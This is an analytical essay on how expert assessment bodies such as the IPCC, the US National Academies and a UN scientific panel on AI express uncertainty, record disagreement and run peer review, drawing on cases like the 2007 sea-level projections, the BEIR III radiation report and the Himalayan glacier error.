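A scenario describes a possible future without giving its probability. The OECD's four scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from stalled progress to accelerating progress, and the OECD regards all four as plausible. This helps a ministry that wants to test a plan against different futures, but is less useful to one that has to choose a single plan. Since only one of the four can happen, at least one must have a probability of 25 per cent or less, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Readers cannot tell which one from the word "plausible".

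A forecast gives a probability, which anyone can later compare with what happened. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experienced forecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists in AI and other fields gave it 8.6 per cent. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

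A panel that relied on either group in 2022 would have written "very unlikely" and misled its readers. One such miss proves little, because an event with an 8 per cent chance should happen about one time in twelve. But both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the same tournament. The institute could find this out because the groups had given numbers. It could not have checked a panel's description of the gold medal as "a major open challenge" in the same way.

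Quoting a forecasting group also lets an assessment body publish a number without endorsing it. The writers can report that a named group of experts put the chance at 20 per cent, describe the group's record, and state their own confidence in the forecast. To make forecasts comparable across editions, the body must ask the same kind of group each time. A rise from 20 to 35 per cent means little if the first figure came from economists and the second from engineers at AI companies.

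### Whether probability words promise too much

There is a reasonable argument against using any of this for AI. Climate scientists can justify "very likely" with more than a century of measurements and well-tested physics. AI researchers have a few years of benchmark scores for systems that companies replace every few months, and no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. If the UN panel wrote that loss of control over AI was "unlikely (0–33%)", newspapers would report the figure as a measurement, when it would be the opinion of 40 people.

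The IPCC's rules already allow for part of this. When authors cannot measure something or know little about its causes, the guidance tells them to describe the evidence and level of agreement without stating confidence or likelihood. It also forbids using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. An AI panel that followed these rules would attach probabilities to few of its findings, and readers would know which findings had enough support to justify one.

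Ordinary words do not avoid the problem either. Budescu's participants easily turned words into percentages, and readers of an AI report will do the same with "plausible" or "may". If the report gives no numbers, each reader will supply their own, and two governments could get very different ideas of the risk from the same sentence.

A single term can misrepresent a divided panel. Suppose that half of the UN panel's members put the chance of some harm by 2035 at 5 per cent and the other half at 60 per cent. The average is 32.5 per cent, which falls just inside "unlikely", although half of the members think the harm more likely than not and nobody's estimate is near the average. The panel should then print "low agreement" and both figures. It would discover the division only if members wrote down their estimates before discussing them, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise.

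The case for the confidence scale is therefore stronger than for the likelihood scale, because it requires no invented numbers and much of the dispute about AI risk is about how good the evidence is. The UN panel could begin in 2027 with perhaps ten main findings, each with terms for evidence and agreement and a paragraph of reasons. It could add a likelihood, with the percentages printed in the sentence, to findings that people will be able to check, such as whether a system will pass a named test by a given date.

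The members should settle their confidence terms before they draft and keep them until the panel changes in 2029. If a later panel redefines "high confidence", as the IPCC did in 2010, it could label its main findings under both the old and new definitions for one edition.

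## Drafting to consensus and recording disagreement

Authors who write down their estimates before a discussion will often find that they disagree, and must then decide what to print. Most assessment bodies work by consensus and rarely vote. The authors revise a passage until nobody objects strongly enough to block it. This gives governments a single answer, and it catches mistakes because each claim has to get past colleagues who doubt it. But it also changes the text in ways that readers can't see.

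### How agreement changes a text

Suppose three authors have to give a range for sea level rise by 2100. One thinks 0.2 to 0.6 metres, another 0.3 to 0.9, and another 0.5 to 2. If they print only the values that all three accept, the range is 0.5 to 0.6 metres, which looks precise but is narrow only because they disagree so much. If they print every value that at least one of them accepts, the range is 0.2 to 2 metres, which reflects all their views but is hard for an engineer designing a sea wall to use. Real authors are less mechanical, but a claim that one member rejects is still harder to keep than one nobody minds, and somebody usually rejects the extremes.

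Authors also tend to leave effects that are hard to calculate out of their main results. They can estimate fairly well how much seawater expands as it warms, but not how fast a glacier will slide into the sea, so expansion goes into the table of results and the glacier gets a sentence underneath. Anyone who uses only the table is assuming that the glacier will not speed up, which perhaps none of the authors believes.

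The previous report's figure also has an advantage. Individuals anchor on earlier figures, and committee procedure reinforces this. Nobody has to justify keeping the old figure, but an author who wants to change it has to persuade colleagues who are short of time.

Anchoring can hold an estimate too high as easily as too low. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists also lean towards the less alarming answer. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it to the value scientists place on restraint and to critics punishing false alarms more than missed dangers.

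Their example of a false alarm is a NASA warning from 1992. In January that year, the agency's scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds that drive the reaction did not form, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11, after an unusually long cold spell, Arctic ozone fell to its lowest recorded level.

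Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that climate scientists' best guesses for many scenarios were more pessimistic than those in IPCC reports. He attributed this to a fear of crying wolf too often. If he is right, IPCC authors were less than candid about their own judgement, even though no outsider was censoring them.

### Sea level in the 2007 report

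The most closely studied case is the IPCC's fourth report. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. In 2001 the IPCC judged that it would be stable until 2100. In early 2002 Larsen B, a large floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster into the ocean. Parts of the West Antarctic sheet were also changing much more quickly than computer models predicted.

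Brysse and colleagues list four options the authors had. They could have used the ice-sheet models and warned readers about the models' faults. They could have published several rough estimates from simpler methods, although most of that work had not yet passed peer review. They could have presented their figures as a probable lower limit. They chose the fourth option, which was to add up the parts they could calculate (expanding water, melting glaciers and melting at the surface of the ice sheets) and assume that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its recent rate. This gave a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres.

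| IPCC report | Projected rise, all emissions scenarios | Period | Rapid changes in ice flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | 1990 to 2100 | Left out for West Antarctica, which the authors thought stable |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | 1980–1999 to 2090–2099 | Left out, with a warning in the text |
| 2013 | 0.28–0.98 m | 1986–2005 to 2100 | Estimated, with a separate warning about Antarctic collapse |
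| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m | 1995–2014 to 2100 | Better-understood processes in the range, others in a separate high-end account |

The top of the IPCC's projected range for sea-level rise fell from 0.88 metres in 2001 to 0.59 metres in 2007, just as the ice sheets were starting to look less stable. Most of the fall came from a change in method. Few readers of the table in the 2007 summary will have found the footnote explaining that the 2001 projections ran to 2100 rather than the 2090s, and that the 2001 ranges would have been similar if the uncertainties had been treated in the same way.

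In September 2007 Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues complained in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn policymakers' attention to the expected outcome and away from the extremes. They argued that few governments still doubted the basic science, so a fuller account of the uncertainty would be more useful than another show of unity. They pointed out that the physical science summary did not mention West Antarctica, although the IPCC could have asked specialists for estimates.

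In January 2008, five of the IPCC's authors, including Solomon and Alley, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report*. They accused the critics of "several misleading statements" and pointed to warnings in the summary's text. They had a fair point, since the summary said that faster ice flow could add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the top of the range if it grew in line with temperature, and that nobody could rule out more. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that people quote the numbers in a table and ignore the qualifications, and that the 59-centimetre maximum was already widely repeated in public debate without a caveat.

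A rough calculation suggests how much the caveat mattered. Early this century, satellites recorded a rise of about 3.2 millimetres a year, and that rate was growing by about 0.8 millimetres a year each decade. If both trends continued, the sea would rise by about 0.67 metres between 2005 and 2100, with 0.36 of that from the acceleration. This is above the table's maximum of 0.59 but below the 0.79 that comes from adding the 0.2 in the text. Extending a trend for a century isn't a forecast, and a great deal depends on future emissions. But the report's number seems to have been reasonable, and the important part of it was in the text, where few people looked.

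### What the interviews can show

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on IPCC documents and later interviews with many of the scientists involved. The scientists interviewed agreed that new observations were the main reason the earlier consensus had collapsed, and none mentioned pressure to agree. This goes against the simplest version of the criticism, in which a committee bullies its pessimists into silence.

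O'Reilly and colleagues instead found mostly organisational causes. The 2001 report had a chapter on sea level, while the 2007 outline spread the subject over several chapters with new writing teams. Elsewhere, IPCC authors printed the full spread of plausible results for climate sensitivity, and the working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated its confidence in it. So the IPCC's rules did not prevent the physical-science volume from including a range. In 2013 the IPCC gave sea level its own chapter again.

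Brysse and colleagues looked for a wider pattern by comparing IPCC projections with what happened afterwards. The 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had simulated. In the cases they reviewed, projections had mostly been about right or too low. In the book *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer, Oreskes and several colleagues compared assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They described how assessors strongly wanted to speak with one voice because the assessors expected the public to read open disagreement as ignorance.

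These studies are good evidence of how the authors reasoned and divided up the work. They are weaker evidence about cause, since nobody can rerun the 2007 report with different authors. The interviews took place between 2008 and 2011, after a public quarrel, when the IPCC's authors had reason to defend their decision. Oppenheimer had been one of the main critics before he became one of the researchers. Some support comes from Curry (2012), a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, she found no "shenanigans" in this case and blamed overconfidence in 2001 and a failure in 2007 to explain what had changed since then and why.

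A general lean towards caution is more doubtful. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed. The IPCC's statements on hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a separate group of ten experts. Its 2007 report was too cautious about ice sheets but far too alarming about Himalayan glaciers. Several of the comparisons that Brysse and colleagues cite use overlapping data on the same few quantities, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Fourteen matched the observed warming after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Alexis Berg, a Harvard researcher, similarly wrote in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate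 change lacks supporting evidence* that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

The lean towards caution therefore seems to appear mainly where a process is poorly understood, potentially large and missing from the models. Such a process can also turn out to be smaller than feared, so a panel that routinely raised its estimates to correct for timidity would sometimes overestimate. It is safer to state what the main estimate leaves out.

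### A radiation committee that disagreed in print

The National Academies faced open disagreement in a committee on low-level radiation. In 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency asked for an update of a 1972 report on the subject, known as BEIR after the committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation. The update became BEIR III, the third report in the series, and the committee's hardest task was to estimate how many cancers small doses cause.

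Small doses of radiation cause few extra cancers, and these look like any other cancers, so only a very large study could detect them. In *The Impact of the 1980 BEIR-III Report on Low-Level Radiation Risk Assessment*, Fabrikant (1981), a member of the BEIR-III committee, explained that if researchers need 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed people to detect the effect at 100 rads (an old unit of dose), they need about 100,000 of each at 10 rads and 10 million of each at 1 rad. Because nobody could run a study that large, the committee had to estimate the risk at low doses by extending a curve from high-dose data, largely from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

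The answer depends mostly on the shape of the curve. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 rads cause 10,000 extra cancers in a million people. If risk is proportional to dose (the linear model), 1 rad causes 100 extra cancers. If risk is proportional to the square of the dose (the quadratic model), 1 rad causes one. A mixture of the two (the linear-quadratic model) gives about 50 if both parts contribute equally at 100 rads. The three curves agree at 100 rads but differ by up to a factor of 100 at 1 rad.

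In May 1979 the Academy released a version of the report. Edward Radford, the committee's chairman, favoured the linear model. Harald Rossi, a member from Columbia University, favoured the pure quadratic one and countered with a minority report. The Academy stopped distributing the report after learning that a significant number of members thought the cancer section did not reflect the range of opinion on the committee. Seven members, not including Radford or Rossi, redrafted the section under Fabrikant's leadership, and the whole committee reviewed the new draft.

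The National Research Council published the final version, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*, in July 1980. Most members preferred the linear-quadratic model, and they used the linear model to set an upper limit on the risk and the pure quadratic to set a lower one. Radford and Rossi still refused to endorse the report, and each wrote a dissent, Radford arguing that the risk was higher and Rossi that it was lower. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, told the agency that the delay had been necessary to avoid "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists". He added that an agency that wanted to be cautious could use the linear estimates, and one that wanted the scientists' best judgement could use the linear-quadratic ones.

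This was candid and useful, but the agency waited another 14 months and got a range so wide that it could defend very different safety standards from the same report.

The next full report, the National Research Council's *Health Effects of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1990), moved towards Radford's position. It used a linear model for solid cancers and kept a linear-quadratic one for leukaemia. Its risk estimates were three to four times higher than those of 1980, largely because scientists had recalculated the doses the Japanese survivors received and followed the survivors for longer. In 2005 another committee concluded that the evidence mostly supported a linear model with no safe threshold. The National Academies' *Low levels of ionizing radiation may cause harm* summarises that finding and acknowledges that some researchers had thought this model exaggerated the risk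 and others that it understated the risk. According to Jan Beyea, the scientific establishment in the United States and many other countries accepts the linear model, but with "spirited dissent".

Radford's view was closer to the later reports than the committee majority's was, although he could not have proved it in 1980. Because the Academy printed his reasons, readers comparing the 1980 and 1990 reports could see that the new committee had adopted a position that a qualified minority already held. If the Academy had published only the majority's view, the change would have looked like a reversal.

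The 1980 report also gives the Academy's rule for dissents at the time. Dissenting statements were not reviewed, neither the committee nor the staff could edit them, and the Academy took no responsibility for their content. The Academies still aim for consensus and still allow a member who cannot accept a conclusion to attach a signed statement. In a 2002 report on fuel economy standards, two of the 13 members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, explained in an appendix why they disputed the finding that smaller, lighter cars had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993. A dissent on one finding helps a reader more than a refusal to endorse a whole report, because it shows exactly which finding members disagreed on.

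### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to collect private estimates before the discussion. In a more formal version, expert elicitation, specialists put probabilities on something that nobody can yet measure. In one common method, each expert first answers test questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving a low, a middle and a high figure for each. The organisers score the experts on how often the truth falls inside their ranges and how narrow the ranges are. They then ask the real questions and give more weight to the experts who did well.

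Elicitation was available to the IPCC's authors in 2007. In an exercise that David Vaughan and John Spouge published in 2002, specialists estimated about a 5 per cent chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet would be raising sea level by at least a centimetre a year within 200 years. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the test-question method with 22 ice-sheet experts. The experts' combined judgement implied about a one in twenty chance that total sea-level rise would exceed two metres if the world warmed by 5°C by 2100.

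The drawback is that readers can mistake the numbers for measurements, when they depend on who took part. Experts who share the same training and read the same papers may also share the same mistakes. It is also harder to write good test questions about whether a future AI system will evade its operators than about ice sheets, where specialists can practise on questions about past melting. Organisers could use questions about recent benchmark scores and adoption figures, but someone who predicts benchmark results well may be no better than anyone else at judging loss of control.

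Printing the spread of views takes little extra work once the authors have written down their estimates, but it makes the report easier to misuse, because a company can accurately quote the low end and a campaigner the high end. The authors can limit this by printing how many members hold each view. Fabrikant's account makes clear that most of the radiation committee preferred the middle curve, which a reader could not have worked out from two dissents at opposite extremes.

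Signed dissents are better suited to a small number of deep disputes. Each dissenter has to set out an argument, which a later panel can test against new evidence. But nobody reviewed the 1980 dissents, so a weak one could have been published alongside a carefully checked report. Signing is also usually riskier for an official or a company employee, who may not want an employer to see which side they took, than for a professor with a permanent post. An unsigned count ("six members disagreed") protects such members, but later panels won't know whom to ask about the disagreement.

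In 2007, Oppenheimer and colleagues went further and suggested fewer full assessments and more short, focused reports by small groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". Two teams that work separately on the same question cannot anchor on each other's views, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence. Using two teams takes twice as many specialists, so a body could do this for only one or two questions at a time.

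Assessment authors also have ways to deal with severe outcomes they cannot rule out. In 2013 the IPCC's sea-level authors took the range that covered 90 per cent of the models' results and, without changing it, labelled it "likely" (at least a 66 per cent chance) to allow for what the models might be missing.

In 2021 the IPCC went further and reported the worst sea-level outcomes separately. Its main range, which reaches 1.01 metres by 2100 under the highest emissions, includes only processes the authors understood fairly well. It leaves out others, in particular the possible collapse of tall ice cliffs. When a floating ice shelf breaks up, it can leave a cliff too high to support its own weight, and each collapse may expose another cliff behind it. The summary warns that, with these processes included, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 and five metres by 2150 under very high emissions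 "cannot be ruled out". The authors gave this low confidence and drew it as a dashed line above the main projections.

The separation also makes later corrections simpler. *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017) found that including ice-cliff collapse could sharply raise late-century projections under high emissions. A Dartmouth team later ran detailed models of the Thwaites Glacier and concluded that a rapid collapse this century was highly unlikely, according to SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024). If the Dartmouth result holds up, the next authors can lower the dashed line and leave the main range alone. If the IPCC had combined everything into one range in 2021, the next authors would have to explain why the whole projection had dropped.

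Newspapers may report the dashed line as a prediction. This seems to me a smaller problem than the one in 2007, when many readers did not know that anything was missing. Authors can reduce the risk by always printing the confidence level beside the number.

### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a mandate that almost required these methods. In their preliminary report, the members describe their task as documenting international scientific "consensus and disagreements". On the same page, they affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably meaning "unanimous") and write that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". They do not identify any finding on which members disagreed.

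Tucker and colleagues thought this defeated the purpose. They argued that forty experts from different disciplines and regions were bound to disagree and that governments needed to see where. They asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its way of handling minority positions and summaries of its meetings. They overstated the disclaimer by quoting it as "no member endorses every point", when the panel wrote only that no member was expected to endorse every point. The actual wording is even less informative, since it is compatible with both complete agreement and a fierce dispute over the main conclusions.

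Some members probably disagreed about the gravest risks, because AI researchers do. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, the typical respondent put the chance of AI leading to human extinction or something similarly bad at about 5 per cent. But between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10 per cent or more. People on both sides could accept the panel's sentence on the subject, that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The sentence has the same weakness as the overlapping ranges, except that it is vague, whereas the range was too narrow.

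Consensus did not necessarily make the panel timid, though. Its report put catastrophe in the executive summary, which a report designed to avoid drama is unlikely to have done, and Tucker and colleagues complained that it gave catastrophic risk too much space. Fear of a false alarm may be weaker among AI researchers than among the climate scientists whom Brysse and colleagues studied, or the panel's most prominent members may have set the tone. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right without a record of the members' views.

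The panel has a reasonable defence. Its members had three months to cover everything from agriculture to loss of control, and they called the result preliminary. The radiation committee, with 22 members mostly from related fields, needed 14 months to restate the disputed part of one report. A disclaimer that members do not necessarily endorse every point is also honest on a panel this varied, since a specialist in computer vision cannot vouch for a finding about children's mental health.

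The members were also open about the weakness of the evidence. They compared two studies of employment. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They suggested that different institutions explained the gap. They also listed seven areas in which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, the labour market and biological weapons. On productivity, they noted that forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. Reporting a dispute this way is useful because readers can see what evidence would settle it.

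However, these passages describe disagreements between studies, and gaps that all the members could acknowledge without conceding anything to one another. The mandate covers disagreement among scientists, and the panel included 40 of them. Lack of time explains why the panel did not write up each dispute at length, but not why it gave no counts of members' views. Rating ten main findings on an online form would have taken each member about an hour, and the secretariat could have printed the totals in a table.

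The General Assembly's resolution does not prevent the panel from doing this in 2027, and the members can adopt the rule themselves. In practice, each member could rate the main findings privately before the first full draft and again before publication. The panel would print both sets of totals without names, add a paragraph of reasons wherever more than, say, five members disagreed, and let any member sign a dissent of up to a page. Comparing the two sets would show whether discussion had changed members' minds or only the wording. If members moved towards agreement without new evidence, their successors should know that before relying on the result.

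## Running the review: what reviewers change

Assessment bodies ask outsiders to read their drafts before publication because a panel can agree on every sentence of a report and still be wrong. Reviewers can expose an error or a dispute that the authors have played down, but they can also press the authors to drop a finding that somebody dislikes. The National Academies and the IPCC run their reviews very differently, and each has had a well-known failure.

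### Closed review and open review

The National Academies review drafts in private. Staff send out a draft only when every committee member is satisfied with it. Reviewers also receive the statement of task, so they can check whether the committee has answered the question it was given. The National Academies ask them to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings.

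The reviewers stay anonymous to the committee. One or two outside experts act as arbiters and decide whether the committee has dealt with the comments properly. Once the arbiters are satisfied and the committee members have approved the revised draft, nobody may make more than minor editorial corrections. Even after publication, the Academies ask reviewers not to disclose their comments or what the committee changed.

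The IPCC accepts almost anyone who can show some relevant expertise as a reviewer. According to the IPCC, 1,891 experts and 47 governments sent 78,007 comments on the sixth cycle's physical-science report. Of these, 23,462 were on the first draft, 51,387 on the second, and 3,158 on the final draft of the summary, which only governments review. The three working groups' main reports and the synthesis report together received 206,478 comments (IPCC, 2024). Authors may reject any comment but have to explain why.

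Each IPCC chapter has at least two review editors. They help find reviewers, check how the authors deal with comments, and advise on how to handle disputes. Unlike the Academies' arbiters, they cannot hold back a chapter until they are satisfied.

The IPCC created the role of review editor in 1999, after a quarrel over its second assessment report. The physicist Frederick Seitz and others had accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review because a lead author changed a chapter after the final plenary. The governments had agreed to the change, but the rules were unclear about when the review ended.

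In *Peer Review* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's procedures, a lead author of the 2021 report writes that one of the three review editors for their report chapter was exceptionally diligent and the other two were less so. The writer is sympathetic, since the review editors had to check thousands of comments on a 100,000-word text while also doing their day jobs.

### The dietary report that did not appear

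Closed review can stop a report. The Academies' Recommended Dietary Allowances are the daily amounts of nutrients that healthy people should get. The Academies had revised them about every five years since 1943, and the US government used them to plan school lunches and other food aid.

In 1985 a committee under Henry Kamin, a biochemist at Duke University, wanted to lower the allowances for vitamins A and C. Members later published their reasoning in journal articles, which put the vitamin C allowance at 40 milligrams a day for men and 30 for women, down from 60 for both. Journalists reported on the draft during the review. Critics feared that officials would use lower allowances to "prove" that fewer people were malnourished, according to Education Week's *Review of Diet Standards Dropped* (1985).

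On 7 October 1985 Frank Press, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to the director of the National Institutes of Health that the Academies would not issue the report. Press (1985) blamed "an impasse" between the committee and its reviewers, which he attributed to scientific differences of opinion.

Kamin remembered it differently. In the Los Angeles Times' *Requirements for Vitamins A and C Disputed*, he recalled a letter from Press saying that only vitamins A and C remained unresolved. He said he had asked several times for scientific criticism of those two sections but never received any, and then heard nothing more until the October letter.

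Outsiders could not tell who was right because the comments were confidential. The reviewers may have had strong scientific objections, or they may have worried about how the government would use the new figures. In *Science on Stage*, Hilgartner (2000) uses the episode as one of three case studies of Academies reports on diet. He compares advisory bodies to theatre companies, which control what the audience sees and keep the rest backstage. In 1985 outsiders had already heard about the draft, so they knew about the dispute but could not see the arguments.

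When the radiation committee split five years earlier, the Academy had printed signed dissents from committee members, but it had no similar way to print a dispute between a committee and its reviewers. Kamin's committee would not change its figures and the reviewers would not accept them, so Press published nothing.

A new group drew on the old draft and published the next edition in 1989. Its allowances of vitamins A and C for most adults were the same as in the 1980 edition. A nutritionist comparing the two editions would have concluded that the experts had seen no reason to change the allowances, even though the previous committee had wanted to cut both.

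The reviewers may still have been right about vitamin C. In 2000 another Academies panel raised the allowance to 90 milligrams for men and 75 for women, mainly because of the amount of it that white blood cells can hold. Kamin's committee had concentrated on preventing scurvy and keeping a reserve in the body. Much of the disagreement was probably about what an allowance is for, and a published exchange could have made that clear in 1985.

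### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's reviewers cannot block a report, so its authors can make the opposite mistake of overlooking them. In the 2007 volume on impacts, the chapter on Asia put the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The next sentence said their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The two sentences contradict each other, and the Himalayas have only about 33,000 square kilometres of glaciers.

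The numbers probably come from a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, which concerned all glaciers outside the polar regions and the year 2350. Graham Cogley and colleagues later calculated that the Himalayan glaciers would have had to melt about 25 times as fast as they did in the late twentieth century to vanish by 2035.

David Saltz, an ecologist at Ben-Gurion University, noticed the contradiction during the review and wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear," according to Scientific American. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University also questioned the conclusion, and the authors replied that they had been unable to get the studies she suggested. Scientific American reported at least three critical reviewers, including the Indian government, but The Hindu reported two, neither of them Indian.

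Adding reviewers would not have prevented this error, because at least two people noticed the problem with the glaciers and the authors left the text as it was. Having ten reviewers instead of two is still a good idea, because it makes errors more likely to be noticed. In an experiment published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, papers in which they had deliberately planted nine major errors. Reviewers found fewer than three on average in the first paper. If a single reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing an error, ten reviewers working independently will all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

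The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the IPCC found that some comments "were not adequately considered" and blamed the authors and review editors (Inside Climate News, *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*). Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review, suspected that the authors had been "overwhelmed by the number of comments", though he acknowledged he was speculating (Science News, *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes*). The 2007 report had drawn about 90,000 comments.

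The council's reviewers wanted review editors to use their authority more fully and to sort the comments. Soon after the comments arrived, the review editors would write a summary of the most important issues. Authors would then answer those in detail, answer other substantive comments briefly, and not answer editorial comments.

The IPCC strengthened its guidance for review editors but still required authors to answer editorial comments. In the sixth cycle, the physical-science group also asked review editors to report sections that too few people had reviewed. Its support unit went back through the comments and made chapter teams answer any they had missed. These changes make it harder to overlook a comment, but they also add work. According to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), many of the physical-science authors found the duty to answer every comment a significant burden.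 Some suggested dropping written answers to editorial comments, as the council had recommended 13 years earlier.

If an author needs ten minutes to read, discuss and answer a comment, 78,007 comments take roughly 13,000 hours, or 56 hours for each of the report's 234 authors and review editors. If 30 per cent of the comments concern only style or minor points, not answering them would free almost 4,000 hours for comments like Saltz's.

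The timetable also wastes some of this effort. The IPCC's support unit needs about four months to send out the first draft, collect comments and compile them. The authors keep rewriting in the meantime, so many of the comments they must answer are about text that has already changed.

### Who comments, and on which pages

In *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022) analysed reviews from the IPCC's fourth and fifth cycles. They sorted the comments on four chapters of the fifth report's volume on impacts into five categories. About half concerned the science itself, such as a doubtful statement or a missing perspective. Another 30 per cent concerned style and minor points, including typing errors, and the rest were about references and policy.

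They also found that reviewers made, on average, 35 per cent of their comments on the first quarter of a chapter and only 18 per cent on the last. Leaving out the executive summaries, which attract many comments, hardly changed this. Some of the neglected pages were tables or introductions, but others were case studies and specialised topics. The claim about the Himalayan glaciers was in a case study near the end of its chapter.

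A controversial subject can draw far more comments from reviewers than its place in the report deserves. In one chapter, a page and a half on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate to counter warming) drew 53 comments, about 35 a page, compared with an average of ten. An AI panel should expect something similar with any paragraph on human extinction. A paragraph on the accuracy of crop-disease software might get no comments.

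Developed countries supplied at least 80 per cent of IPCC reviewers in every working group for which Palutikof and colleagues had separate figures. The nationality of a working group's co-chairs also mattered. The Netherlands provided 61 reviewers for the volume on cutting emissions when one of its co-chairs was Dutch, and 21 in the next cycle. Germany's number rose from 30 to 77 when a German became co-chair. The UN panel's co-chairs are a Canadian and a Filipino, so an open call might bring many more reviewers from Canada and the Philippines than from Brazil or Nigeria unless the secretariat recruits people there.

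The IPCC's own support staff wrote almost half of the 391 comments on the first draft of its regional chapter on Central and South America. Without those comments, the chapter would have had little review at that stage.

Palutikof and colleagues judged the process "fit for purpose". Several of them had helped to run the reviews they studied, so an outsider might have been more critical. They left the authors' responses to the comments for another paper, so they can show that most comments were about substance, but not that the comments improved the text.

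### Which comments change the text

Evidence from academic journals suggests that authors fix wording much more readily than they revisit their analysis. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) compares reviewers' comments with what authors did about them. Authors made changes in response to 94 per cent of requests to reword text and every request to improve readability, but only 37 per cent of requests for additional or different analyses. Some of the rejected requests were probably unreasonable, and new analyses take much more time than rewording. But these authors needed an editor's approval to be published, which gave them more reason to comply than IPCC authors have.

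*Peer Review* describes a similar pattern at the IPCC. Comments that dispute how a report frames an issue may have no effect unless many people support them. In the review of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, many reviewers objected to its treatment of bioenergy with carbon capture, which means growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. They doubted that it could work on the enormous scale the draft implied, but the report kept its framing.

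*Boundary Work and Interpretations in the IPCC Review Process* (Hansson, Anshelm and colleagues, 2021) examines how IPCC authors deflected these objections, for example by replying that the IPCC may not prescribe policy. In *Peer Review*, the writer admits to having sometimes given the same answer. The UN panel will be able to use it too, because its reports must also be "non-prescriptive".

The best measurements of what changes an IPCC text concern governments. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) starts with all 4,954 comments that governments sent on the final draft of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions. Two assistants compared the draft with the revised version and recorded whether the IPCC authors had acted on each comment. Of the 3,646 comments left after excluding editorial ones and some that were hard to classify, the IPCC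 authors incorporated about 31 per cent, and about 8 per cent led them to delete something. These revisions came before the approval session, where governments have much more power.

Authors were more likely to accept a government's comments when academics from its country were among those responsible for the passage. In a paragraph on energy demand, for instance, British academics made up 12 per cent of the relevant authors, which raised the chance that the authors would accept a British comment by about nine percentage points. Crippa and Bayer suggest that academics have career reasons to please a government that awards appointments and sets research priorities. They do not think that governments pressure authors, because they found no clear effect for authors employed by ministries, companies or other organisations.

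A more innocent explanation is that a government may be unusually well informed about the subjects in which its own scientists specialise. Crippa and Bayer compared comments on the same paragraph and allowed for some governments writing better comments in general, but they could not allow for this difference between subjects. Britain may have several authors on energy demand because it has many experts on the subject, and some of those experts may help the government write its comments.

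Crippa and Bayer also tested their explanation in an experiment. They showed 167 former IPCC authors invented draft sentences, each with an invented government comment, and varied which country the comment supposedly came from. Respondents were no more willing to accept comments from their own country. But the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, and respondents knew their answers would not change a real report.

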